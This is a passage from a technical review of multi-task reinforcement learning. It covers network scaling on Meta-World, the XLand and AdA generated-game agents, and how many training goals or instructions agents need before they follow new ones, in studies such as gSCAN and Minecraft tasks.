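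Excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, the network averaged 126% of human performance on the 41 games. Networks that specialised in one game still did better. Lee and colleagues tested the network on the held-out games only after training it further on 1% of the recordings from each, so the experiment did not test zero-shot play. After that training, the network did better than one that had learned each new game from scratch by another method.

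"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" varied the size of the network but not the number of games. Going from 10 million to 200 million parameters improved the decision transformer on both trained and held-out games. With CQL, a temporal-difference method, larger networks did no better on the trained games and much worse on the held-out ones. Each result comes from a single training run.

Gato, the agent in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), also learned by imitation. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) puts Gato's training data at more than 63 million demonstrations from various simulators. Lee and colleagues point out that nearly all of these were of expert quality, and that Gato needed a recording of an expert as a prompt when it was run. The recording took the place of a command, but making it required an expert who could already do the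 task.

### Ten tasks, fifty tasks and bigger networks

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as closing a door or putting a wrench on a peg. They share the same workspace, inputs and actions, which makes them much more alike than Atari games. Researchers usually train on 10 of them (MT10) or all 50 (MT50).

Many teams designed special networks to limit interference between tasks on Meta-World. PaCo builds each task's parameters by mixing a shared set, and MOORE combines several expert subnetworks. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) retrained both in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*. PaCo scored 73.6% on MT10, which has 10 tasks, and 58.9% on MT50, which has 50. MOORE scored 83.2% and 72.0%. Adding tasks seems to have lowered both scores, but some of the difference may be due to task difficulty, since the two averages cover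 different tasks.

The special designs also had more parameters than the simple baseline network. McLean and colleagues widened a plain three-layer network until it was as large as each special one, and it matched or beat them all. Widening it further improved performance, with diminishing returns.

Most of the benefit came from the critic, which estimates values, rather than the actor, which chooses actions. Shrinking the actor's layers from 1,024 units to 400 or 200 made little difference on MT10, while shrinking the critic's made performance substantially worse. A plausible reason is that the critic has to represent a different value function for every task. Matthews and colleagues' network, which had one output per goal, had lost some of its easy goals because of a different kind of capacity limit.

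McLean and colleagues also counted dormant neurons, units that have become almost inactive, as a sign that a network was losing its ability to keep learning. On ten tasks, the largest networks had the most dormant neurons, though they still succeeded more often than smaller ones. On fifty tasks, even large networks had almost none, and the results on 25 tasks fit the same pattern. By this measure, adding tasks protected the networks' ability to keep learning, but the team didn't test whether networks with fewer dormant neurons were better at learning something new.

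Adding tasks after a network has finished training is riskier because the new training can overwrite old abilities. Gemini, Google's language model, lost some of its reasoning ability after training on games. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) adds ten tasks to a network trained on 70 while trying to preserve its original skills.

### A larger critic and a different loss

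Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, began with a standard algorithm that did worse when they trained it on many tasks at once than on each alone. They made three changes:

- They used a much larger critic, with normalisation and shortcut connections between layers to keep its training stable.
- They had the critic predict a probability for each of many ranges of value, in place of a single number. Squared error grows with the size of the rewards, whereas this loss treats a miss in a high-scoring task much like a miss in a low-scoring one. They also divided each task's rewards by the highest return reached so far.
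- They gave the network a short list of numbers for each task, which it learned during training. Similar tasks ended up with similar lists.

The resulting agent matched or outperformed separate single-task agents on benchmarks covering 283 tasks in all. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, it matched the best single-task method with one-fortieth as many parameter updates. The larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Gradient conflicts also became rarer as the network grew, so PCGrad may be of little use in a large network.

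One of their experiments comes close to the fair comparison described above. They trained agents on 3, 6 or 9 humanoid tasks and measured success on the three tasks that all the agents shared. Success rose with the number of training tasks, most clearly in the largest networks. When the same agents trained further on three new tasks, those that had started with more tasks or a larger network also did better. The experiment showed no negative transfer, but nine tasks for one body is a small range, and each added task also added more experience.

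In a second test, Nauman and colleagues gave the network 29 new objects without training it further. It had already learned to manipulate 85 objects with a simulated hand, using a separate list of numbers for each. The new objects had no lists, so the researchers tried the old ones. A randomly chosen list worked fairly well, and choosing the best one after about 300 steps of trial raised success to over 90%. The network was in effect handling an old object, and it succeeded because the new objects required much the same movements. A high score here isn't evidence that the network can pursue a goal unlike those it was trained on, because the test can't distinguish doing a new task from repeating a familiar one.

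### Two hundred tasks in one network

Hansen and colleagues used a much wider variety of tasks. They assembled 200 from ten collections, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and Atari games, and each task has one written instruction. Their agent, Newt, plans with a learned world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. Newt extends the method of *TD-MPC2* (2023), which covered 80 tasks.

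Larger networks and training batches helped Newt, up to a point. But on three of the collections, including Atari, it did poorly, often only about as well as plain imitation. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the tasks in these collections have too little in common. For Atari, they also gave the agent the console's raw memory, whose contents mean different things in different games.

Instructions raised the average score from 0.371 to 0.438, out of a maximum of 1. The gain was greatest where the scene did not reveal the task, as in a set of jobs at one desk. We would expect this from the ambiguity bound.

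On 20 held-out tasks, Newt scored 0.192 before further training, compared with 0.013 for an untrained network. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, Newt scored 0.868 and the network that started untrained scored 0.480. Training on the 200 tasks therefore gave Newt a good start on new ones, but it could rarely do them without further practice.

Part of the difficulty lay in the instructions. In six new pushing tasks, the correct instruction named an object that no training instruction had mentioned, and Newt succeeded in 0.3% of trials. When Hansen and colleagues wrote "cube" instead, a wrong but familiar word, success rose to 21.0%. Newt could evidently do some of the pushing, but the new word interfered. In picking tasks, Newt did better with the correct word, succeeding in 10.5% of trials, compared with none for "cube". The success rates don't show whether these failures were collapse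 or incapacity.

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called MR.Q on the same 200 tasks. MR.Q also learns to predict the results of its actions, but only to improve its internal features, not to plan. It learned faster than Newt and ended with a similar score, but it did better on 28 held-out tasks, scoring 0.13 to Newt's 0.09 before further training and 0.62 to 0.55 after 200,000 steps of practice. Both agents had far less training here than Newt had in Hansen and colleagues' main experiment, and the held-out tasks were different, so the 0.09 isn't comparable with the earlier 0.192.

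### Whether size and loss design explain the problem

For tasks as similar as Meta-World's, networks that are too small and rewards on different scales seem to explain most of the performance lost by sharing a network. A plain network of sufficient size did as well as designs built to prevent interference, and Nauman and colleagues eliminated the loss altogether. PopArt's results also support this explanation, since rescaling the returns was enough to restore performance on most of the Atari games.

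Size doesn't help every network, though. Lee and colleagues' CQL agents got no better as they grew, even though CQL already used a loss over ranges of value like the one Nauman and colleagues adopted. Nauman and colleagues found that ordinary critics get worse with size while stabilised ones improve, which may explain the difference. Their agents also learned from fresh experience, while CQL had only recordings. In single-task tests by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, a standard algorithm gained little or nothing from a larger network, but adding the prediction objective improved its results at every size.

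The case for training one network on many tasks is weaker when the tasks differ a lot. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares one agent trained on 26 Atari games with 26 agents trained on one game each. The shared agent had a higher mean score but a lower median, so it did much better in some games and worse in others. The paper attributes the lower median mainly to a few unusual or hard-to-explore games. But a few bad games usually move a median only slightly, so the losses may have been more widespread. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that an undivided world model performs poorly on tasks that look and behave very differently, and they split theirs into modules.

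### Trained tasks and new tasks can part company

Several of these comparisons measured both trained and new tasks:

| What changed | Trained tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 humanoid tasks (Nauman and colleagues) | better | better, after further training |
| Larger decision transformer (Lee and colleagues) | better | better, after further training |
| Larger CQL network (Lee and colleagues) | no better | much worse, after further training |
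| MR.Q in place of Newt (Obando-Ceron and colleagues) | about the same in the end | better, with or without further training |

None of the four shows performance on trained tasks and on new tasks moving in opposite directions. The clearest example is still the regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues, where training on more tasks made the transformer less accurate on those tasks but much better on new ones. If agents behave similarly, scores on trained tasks could sometimes fall while generalisation improves, and a designer who stopped adding tasks at the first drop would then stop too early.

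Common tasks can also absorb rare ones. Hou and Zhao's robot policy almost stopped succeeding at its five new tasks when they added 39 more of the original tasks to its training, which cut the new tasks' share of the set from five sixths to one ninth. If the amount of training stayed the same, each new task also got much less practice, which would lower success even without interference. Hessel and colleagues' unnormalised agent neglected at least half of its games, but because of the size of their rewards, not their rarity.

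In both cases the scores show that the agent failed at the neglected tasks, but testing for absorption requires knowing what it did instead. Hou and Zhao's tasks would allow a direct test because the new and original ones share the same scenes. A scorer could give the robot a new instruction, count how often it carries out the scene's original task, and repeat the count after training with larger shares of the original tasks.

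## XLand and training on automatically generated games

People wrote the tasks in Meta-World and the robot benchmarks one at a time, so each set had tens or hundreds of them. A program can generate far more. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large test of training on tasks generated this way. The researchers trained agents on hundreds of thousands of generated games, then tested them on games they had never played. The games take place in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which up to three players move around, carry objects and get in each other's way.

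### How XLand writes a goal

An XLand goal is a logical formula made of simple relations, called atomic predicates. The four relations are near, on, see and hold. They apply to nine objects (cubes, spheres and pyramids in three colours), five colours of floor, the agent and its opponent. This gives 212 predicates, such as hold(me, purple sphere), and each is either true or false at any moment. Up to three predicates or their negations, joined by "and", form an option, and a goal joins up to three options by "or". For example:

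g = [hold(me, purple sphere) ∧ near(me, yellow cube)] ∨ see(me, opponent)

The reward at each step is

r_g(s) = max over options of (min over the option's predicates of φ(s))

where φ(s) is 1 if the predicate is true in state s and 0 if not. Suppose the agent is holding the purple sphere, but the yellow cube is far away and the opponent is out of sight. The first option is worth min(1, 0) = 0 and the second is worth 0, so the agent earns nothing. If it carries the sphere to the cube, it earns 1 for every step it stays there. An episode lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes.

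The agent receives its own formula and a camera image, but not the other players' formulas. It doesn't see its reward either, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

With three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals. A game gives each player a goal, so there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games. Players' randomly generated goals almost never fully conflicted, so the generator edited them step by step until the game reached a chosen level of competition. Another program builds the worlds out of floor tiles and ramps, then places the objects and players. A world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. A task combines a game, a world and the other players' policies.

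According to DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final round of training played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, totaling 3.4 million tasks. Those games are a tiny share of the possible ones. Similarly, in the regression experiments, the number of training tasks needed grew far more slowly than the space of possible tasks.

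The goals are also highly ambiguous. Every test world contains all nine objects, and the training worlds come from a similar generator, so the scene reveals little about what the agent should do. An agent that ignored its formula would therefore do badly in training. If the 424 goals with just one predicate or its negation were equally likely, the ambiguity would be up to log₂ 424 ≈ 8.7 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for the whole of LIBERO.

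### Goal attention

Stooke and colleagues designed the network around the structure of the formulas. At each step it works roughly as follows:

1. A part with memory summarises what the agent has seen so far, without access to the goal.
2. Another part predicts which of the goal's predicates are true at the moment.
3. The goal acts as a query that picks out the relevant parts of the summary. The network does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, and estimates a value each time.
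4. If an option has a higher estimated value than the whole goal, the agent acts largely as if that option were its goal.

The last step relies on a simple fact. An agent that may satisfy any of several options can always concentrate on one, so

V*(g) ≥ max over options i of V*(g_i)

where V* is the value under the best possible policy. If the network values the whole goal at 40 and one of its options at 55, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Training pushes the value of the whole goal up towards that of the best option.

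Codevilla and colleagues' driving network has a fixed branch for each command, whereas goal attention accepts any formula built from the 212 predicates. Goal attention also lets the agent read different things from its memory for different goals, although the design doesn't force it to.

### Choosing the tasks

Most generated tasks are of little use to an agent at a given moment, because it either fails them completely or has already mastered them. So before training on a proposed task, the agent plays it ten times, and a program that picks random actions does the same. The task goes into training only if it passes three checks:

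- The agent seldom gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
- The agent usually beats the random program, so it has something to build on.
- The random program scores poorly, so luck is not enough.

The thresholds change during training. Several agents train in parallel, and occasionally a weaker agent copies a stronger one's network weights and thresholds, with small random changes to the thresholds.

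This filter could in principle prevent training from correcting a default goal. If an agent always goes to the red object when told to go to the blue one, it gets no reward in any of the ten trials. The filter then rejects the task as too hard, and the agent never gets the practice that would correct the mistake. Regret-based training would instead favour this task, provided it had a good estimate of the best possible reward.

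Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. In every generation after the first, agents spent their first 4 billion steps learning partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent. In the first two generations, an agent earned a point for making its goal true, then another for making it false again, and so on, which encouraged it to move things around. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

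### Scores on held-out games

The test set had 1,678 pairs of a game and a world, each played with seven sets of co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. The training program rejected any game that matched a test game or differed from one only in the colours of the objects, and any world that matched a test world. The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training.

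Raw rewards are hard to compare across games because some goals take much longer to reach than others. The researchers therefore divided the agent's reward in each game by the reward of the best mixture of reference agents they had trained. They then sorted the games by this score, from lowest to highest. With 100 games, the 10th percentile is roughly the score on the tenth-worst game, so a high value means that the agent does well on about 90% of them. Low percentiles can reveal total failure on a small group of games, which an average could hide.

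| Best agent of | Tasks with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

A median of 112% means that the agent beat the reference agents in a typical game, but its play could still be well short of the best possible. The agent earned some reward in 95% of tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the other 5% and concluded that people could not solve them either. Most of these required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. Earning some reward is a low bar, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough, and a relation such as see(purple cube, yellow sphere) can become true by accident. The 10th percentile is stronger evidence, because the reference agents benefit from accidents too.

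On the hand-written tasks, the agent averaged 585 points out of 900, but it never earned any reward in six of the 42.

The filter mattered more than the network design. Removing it lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Training without the exchange of weights and thresholds between agents lowered the score by about 20%, and then replacing goal attention with a simpler design lowered it by about another 30%. The agents without the filter could draw on the same enormous space of goals, so they needed practice on goals they were ready to learn as well as access to many varied ones.

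### How new the held-out goals were

Stooke and colleagues held out whole games, and a game includes the goals of all its players. The agent's own goal in a test game could therefore be one it had often practised against opponents with other goals. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent), which the researchers note did occur in training, though never with an opponent whose goal was to stay out of sight. Because the agent can't see its opponent's goal, the opponent's unfamiliar behaviour counts as part of a new world in the first section's terms, while the seeker's own goal is familiar.

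Test goals with more predicates per option were more likely to be new to the agent. There are 424 goals with a single predicate. If the 700,000 training games were spread evenly over the nine combinations of one to three options and one to three predicates per option, an agent would have met each of those 424 goals about 180 times. There are about 89,000 ways to join two predicates or their negations with "and", so the agent could have met most of these too. But there are about 12.5 million ways to join three. An agent's goal has at most three options, so 700,000 games could cover at most 2.1 million of these combinations, or about a sixth. Most of the three-predicate options in the test were therefore probably new to the agent.

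Even these recombine familiar parts, since all 212 predicates were available in training. The network receives each predicate as a separate code for its relation, colours and shapes. A harder test would leave one predicate out of training, such as hold(me, yellow cube), and then give it to the agent as a goal. That would show whether the agent could work out the goal from "hold", "yellow" and "cube", which it had met in other predicates.

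In RoboFollow, however, π0.5 usually chose wrongly when new instructions recombined attributes from training. Its 75 training tasks covered far fewer combinations than the XLand agents saw, and it had to interpret sentences, whereas XLand agents receive a formula with its parts already separated. The two projects differ in too many other ways to tell which of these differences mattered more.

### Trial and error in unfamiliar games

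Some of the hand-written tasks put the agent in situations that the training generator could not produce. In one, it had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp led to. The agent walked around and threw objects until a slab landed partly on the upper floor. It then used a gadget that freezes objects to hold the slab in place, and climbed up.

In another task, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it reached the right arrangement by chance and stopped moving the cubes.

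Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may experiment as a general fallback when it can't work out what to do. Until the cubes are in place, this looks much like aimless shuffling, though it would not be default-goal collapse. The best evidence that the agent was trying to follow its command is that it then stopped, since it couldn't see its reward and had to recognise success itself. The network's internal activity supports this, as the researchers could use a simplified map of it to tell rewarded states from unrewarded ones at least 80% of the time. But the slab and the cubes are single episodes that the researchers chose as illustrations, and they don't report how often the behaviour occurred.

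In some of the tasks it failed, the agent fell into a chasm between it and the object it had to reach, and could not get out. The training worlds contained no such traps. An agent that falls in on its way to the right object is pursuing its goal, but it scores zero, the same as an agent that heads for the wrong object or wanders.

### Whether the scores could reveal a fallback

The percentile scores count only the reward for the commanded goal, so they can't distinguish default-goal collapse from incapacity. That distinction would be unusually easy to draw in XLand because the simulator can evaluate all 212 predicates at every step. Researchers could calculate what a failed episode would have earned under thousands of other goals. If failing agents satisfied some common training goal much more often than a wandering agent does, that would be collapse. Stooke and colleagues did not report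 such a count.

One of their experiments offers indirect evidence on this. The researchers took 500 test tasks with one-predicate goals and changed the goal a third of the way through a lengthened episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well on the new goal as a copy whose memory was wiped at the switch, so it evidently didn't keep pursuing the old goal. The researchers think goal attention may be responsible, because the agent builds up its memory without reference to the goal. The test doesn't rule out a longer-lasting default from training, which would affect both copies equally. Its one-predicate goals were also the size most likely to be familiar to the agent.

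On a selection of hand-written tasks, the agent at first earned 39% of the 900-point maximum. After 100 million more training steps on each task, which took about half an hour, it earned 77%. New agents given only this training earned 9%. In one task, the agent had to lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor. It never succeeded at first, but did so consistently after the extra training, which was only 0.05% of what it had already had. By Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, the first failure may therefore not have been a lack of ability. To call it goal misgeneralisation, we would also need to know what the agent was pursuing.

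### The Adaptive Agent and hidden rules

The next version of XLand shifted the variety from goals to rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added production rules, which replace objects with others when some condition holds. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them. The task can hide some or all of its rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. Some rules are dead ends that destroy objects the agent needs.

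Their agent, AdA ("Adaptive Agent"), plays each task several times in a row. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can apply what it learned in one trial to the next. Training episodes had one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. AdA's network weights stay fixed at test time, like those of the transformers that inferred regression rules from examples.

In one hand-written task, AdA had to hold a black cube, but there was none in the world. One hidden rule created the cube when the right objects met, and another destroyed those objects. AdA tried different combinations in its early trials and went for the right objects more directly in later ones. Its score rose with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator. On 30 hand-written tasks, its median score improved about as quickly as that of human players who had practised the controls.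 People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required pushing one object with another, which its training tasks almost never called for.

AdA's goals were simpler than those of the earlier agents. Each was a single relation between two objects or players, or the negation of one, which allows only a few hundred goals. AdA had probably practised every goal in its tests many times, in other worlds and with other rules. The results therefore show how well it handled new worlds, but give little evidence of how it would handle new goals.

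Unlike the earlier agents, AdA also sees its reward. If it starts by pursuing the wrong goal, it can respond to the lack of reward by trying something else, so a default goal may disappear after a trial or two. This makes the agent more useful, but it also means that a high score in a late trial isn't good evidence that AdA follows its goal input, because an agent that ignored the input could in principle find the rewarded state by trial and error. Testing AdA with a blank goal would show how much it depends on the input.

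Bauer and colleagues told AdA how many trials it would get, so it could have explored more when it had more trials. But its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it was told it would get one trial or eight. They suggest that acting the same way in both cases may be the best policy for these tasks, or that their training discouraged giving up early reward to explore.

### Varying the pool of tasks

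Bauer and colleagues generated their tasks in advance, so they could compare a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds × 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds × 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks. The difference was greatest at the 20th percentile, the score an agent meets or exceeds on 80% of tasks. It was also greater for a network with 75 million parameters in its transformer than for one with 23 million, and the researchers infer that larger networks overfit a small pool more easily.

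The totals overstate how many tasks the agents practised. Each agent trained for 25 billion steps, an episode lasts at least 75 steps, and an agent played every accepted task for 30 episodes. Each agent could therefore have trained on at most about 11 million tasks, less than 6% of even the smaller pool, so neither could have run out of new ones. The agents differed in how often they met the same worlds and games in new combinations. The larger pool had more of both, so the experiment can't show whether the extra worlds or the extra games helped.

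Another comparison came closer to changing the variety of tasks while keeping their number steady. One set of agents trained on 50,000 games in 4,000 different worlds. The other trained on 50,000 games in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects, and so had slightly more tasks in total. In the varied worlds, larger networks kept doing better up to 75 million transformer parameters, the largest size tested. In the empty room, performance began to fall beyond 42 million. However, the two sets learned from different teachers at the start and were evaluated on different tests, so Bauer and colleagues call the results only indicative.

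Larger networks also scored higher in the main experiments, which covered sizes from 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters. The gains were greatest on harder tasks and in later trials. But when all sizes were given the same amount of computation, the best was around 57 million parameters. The largest network needed to imitate a smaller trained agent at first, and without doing so it did much worse than a network less than a tenth of its size.

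As with the first XLand agents, selecting tasks made a large difference. AdA did much better with a similar filter than with tasks drawn at random. It did better still with a method that keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent's predictions of its own reward are most wrong, using that error as a rough estimate of regret. This method could keep a task on which the agent always pursues the wrong goal, but only if the agent expects a reward there. If the agent has learned to expect no reward, its prediction is correct and the task's estimated regret is low.

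### Cheaper versions of the experiment

Two pool sizes are too few to locate a threshold like the one in the regression experiments. Training a separate agent for each of many pool sizes in XLand would take a lot of computation, since the main single-player version of AdA took about five weeks to train on 64 of Google's specialised chips.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source alternative to XLand that replaces the 3D world with a simple grid. It includes millions of ready-made tasks, and its baseline agents train at millions of steps per second. At one million steps per second, the 25 billion steps of the pool comparison would take about seven hours. The question of how many goals are enough doesn't depend on 3D graphics, although a step in a grid world teaches an agent less about seeing and moving than a step in XLand. Nikulin and colleagues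 found that the tasks remain challenging for their baseline agents. *Kinetix* (2024) extends open-ended training to physics-based control tasks.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* measured how held-out performance changed with the number of training variants. However, its test was like giving an XLand agent new combinations of the 212 existing predicates, with no new predicates added.

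## Written instructions, and how many are needed before new ones are followed

XLand's agents receive their goals as formulas with the parts already separated. An agent that receives a sentence has to find the parts itself. A new sentence may only recombine familiar words, as "lift the helicopter" does for an agent that has learned "lift the mug" and "find the helicopter". It may also describe a new kind of task, as "summarise this letter" does for a network that has only practised translation.

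Pretraining makes it hard to count the goals an instruction-following agent has encountered. Many of these agents start from a language model already trained on text about most of the tasks a researcher might hold out for testing, so the number of goals in later training understates the agent's experience. The early experiments in simulated rooms avoid this problem because the researchers trained their networks from scratch.

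### New pairs of verb and object

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) trained an agent in a 3D world built with the video game Minecraft. Three verbs (visit, pick up and transform) and six objects gave 18 possible tasks. The agent practised 12 of them, two verbs for each object, and then had to do the other six. The part of the agent that carried out the tasks received the verb and the object as separate codes, while a higher-level controller read the written instructions.

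The agent succeeded in 99.8% of episodes on the trained pairs and 34.8% on the unseen ones, so knowing every verb and every object was not enough. Oh and colleagues then added a training objective based on analogies. It pushes the network to represent the tasks so that the step from one verb to another is the same for every object:

φ(transform, pig) − φ(pick up, pig) ≈ φ(transform, cat) − φ(pick up, cat)

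Here φ is the list of numbers that represents a task. If "pick up cat" is (2, 1), "transform cat" is (2, 4) and "pick up pig" is (5, 1), then "transform pig" must be close to (5, 4), even if the agent has never tried it. With this objective, success on the unseen pairs rose to 99.5%.

If the analogies hold exactly, a table of three verbs and six objects has only 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 independent entries, so eight well-chosen pairs determine the other ten. With 100 verbs and 100 objects, 199 pairs would determine all 10,000. But the designers had to specify which analogies hold. In another test, "interact with" meant picking up some objects and transforming others, and the agent practised it on four of the six objects. On the other two, it succeeded in 2.2% of episodes without the analogies and 99.7% with them. Only the analogies indicated whether each of those two objects should be picked up or transformed.

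The scores don't show what the agent did when it failed. In the "interact with" test without analogies, its average reward was −5.0, the penalty for using all 50 steps without finishing. An agent that did the wrong thing to the right object and then kept going would have received the same reward as one that wandered.

### Learning "not" from 6, 40 or 100 words

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019), an agent did well on new pairs without any analogies. It saw a simulated room in first person and had a fairly standard network. It learned to find 43 objects and to lift 31 of them, and then lifted the other 12 on command almost perfectly. After it practised putting about 20 objects on a bed or a tray, it could do the same with ten others more than 90% of the time. In a smaller version with only three practice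 objects, it succeeded with new ones 63% of the time.

Negation was harder. The room contained two objects, and the instruction was either "find a box" or "find something that is not a box". The agent practised the positive instruction with every object but the negative one with only some of them. The researchers then tested "not" with eight words that had never followed it:

| Words practised with "not" | Correct in training | Correct on new words |
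|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With two objects, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the agent understands "not" in a share p of trials and otherwise picks at random, its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, which puts p at 20% after 40 words and 56% after 100. With six words, accuracy was 40%, lower than the formula gives even when p is zero. The agent went to the named object more often than to the right one, so "not a racket" worked rather like "a racket". Finding the racket was a goal it had practised, so this is default-goal collapse, although the agent chose the named object only ten percentage points more often than it would have by guessing.

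Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five practice objects, which would not help it understand "not a racket". The improvement with more words may be partly due to which words were used, since the list of 100 does not simply extend the list of 40. It contains a lot of furniture, as well as toilet tissue and a pillow, which resemble the toilet roll and cushion in the test.

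The agent's view also affected its success. In a flat grid version of the putting task with three practice objects and the same instructions, agents succeeded on new objects 40% of the time when they saw the whole grid from above and 60% when the view was centred on them. Failing agents sometimes put the wrong object on the bed, a familiar-looking mistake, and sometimes ran out of time without acting decisively, which looked like incapacity.

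### The recombinations that failed in gSCAN

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN to test several kinds of recombination separately. The agent stands on a 6×6 grid and receives a command such as "push the small red square cautiously". "Cautiously" means looking both ways before each step, and "while spinning" means turning a full circle. The network learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations. It must write out all its actions in advance, and its answer is correct only if every action matches.

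A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, tried a general-purpose transformer in which the command and the scene could each influence how the network represents the other. It nearly solved four of the seven tests below and made no progress on the other three:

| What was new in the test | Original network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0% | 99.9% |
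| A red square as the target | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| Calling a medium-sized circle "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| Pushing a heavy square, after only pulling it | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| A target to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% |

Red squares appeared in training only as background objects. When the command included "the red square", the original network succeeded in 8.5% of trials, below the 16.7% expected from walking to an object chosen at random. The network may have learned that red squares are never the target, much as some robots passed over objects that had only been background in their demonstrations. Ruis and colleagues didn't report which objects the network went to instead.

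In the last three tests, the agent usually identified the intended object. Qiu and colleagues found that the transformer ended at the right square in 88% of the "pull while spinning" trials and 98% of the "cautiously" trials, but got the manner wrong. When the target lay to the south-west, it often reached the right row or column but never the target itself. The exact-match score makes these agents look incapable, but they were pursuing most of the commanded goal.

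### What later methods changed

Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022), in *Recursive Decoding*, traced the south-west failure partly to the network planning its actions in advance. They had it choose one action at a time and showed it the updated grid before each new choice. Once the agent has walked far enough south, the remaining trip west is familiar. When they also randomised starting directions, exact matches rose from 0% to 43.6%. On simple walking commands, the agent reached the target by some route in 86% of trials. The same method raised success on action lists longer than any in training from 2.1% to 84.4%. A control network that saw all the intermediate scenes in training but still planned in advance stayed at 0.3% on the south-west test. Most agents already act one step at a time, so this failure is weak evidence about how many goals they need.

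Adverbs allow a more direct test of how many instructions are needed. In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) wrote a program that invents new ways of walking, and added as many as 150 of them to the original four in gSCAN. With all 150, the original network's success rate after five examples of "cautiously" rose from 1% to 76%, but its success rate on "pull while spinning" rose only from 19% to 25%. They then split the network into separate parts for seeing, navigating, handling objects and applying the adverb, and trained only the last part on the extra adverbs. This version reached 77% on "pull while spinning", though its five runs varied widely.

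Most of the gain on "cautiously" came from very few of the added adverbs. When Ruis and Lake replaced the 150 adverbs with a single one, which meant looking both ways but starting with the other side, the network improved almost as much. When they instead removed every adverb of that type and kept the rest, it did only slightly better than with no extra adverbs. They suggest that the network was copying the nearest word it knew. A designer who reported "154 adverbs" would therefore overstate how many mattered much for this test.

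In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) gave an agent examples of related commands along with each new command. One network generates similar commands for the current scene, such as "push the circle while spinning" and "pull the circle". A second produces the actions for each, and a third uses these examples to carry out the new command. Success at "pull while spinning" rose from 22% to 80%. It fell to 30% when the examples containing the adverb were removed, and to 21% without those containing the verb. The method did not help with "cautiously" after one example, because almost nothing in training resembled the required pattern of turns.

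Spilsbury and colleagues avoided pretrained networks in case one had been trained on the test. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming* (2023) uses a pretrained language model, GPT-3, and reports a score of 100% on the first 1,000 cases of each gSCAN test it used. GPT-3 translates the command into a list of facts, and handwritten rules turn the facts into actions. Those rules already define how spinning combines with pulling, so the perfect score doesn't show that a network learned to combine them.

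### Choosing which combinations to train

If agents fail on new combinations, a designer has to decide which combinations to include in training. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) studies 64 robot tasks made from three parts with four options each. Small training sets gave poor results even when they included every option. Robots did better when they had seen the options in pairs. There are 3 × 16 = 48 possible pairs, and each task contains three of them, so 16 well-chosen tasks can cover every pair once. Robots trained on such a set succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the other 48 tasks, while robots trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% overall. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64, because the robots got more practice on each task.

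In experiments with image models, too, the choice of combinations mattered more than the amount of data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), more images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but more varied combinations helped. If a network's features simply add up, as in the analogies for verbs and objects, two combinations for each value are enough. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reports that an even spread of training examples can make up for fewer contexts.

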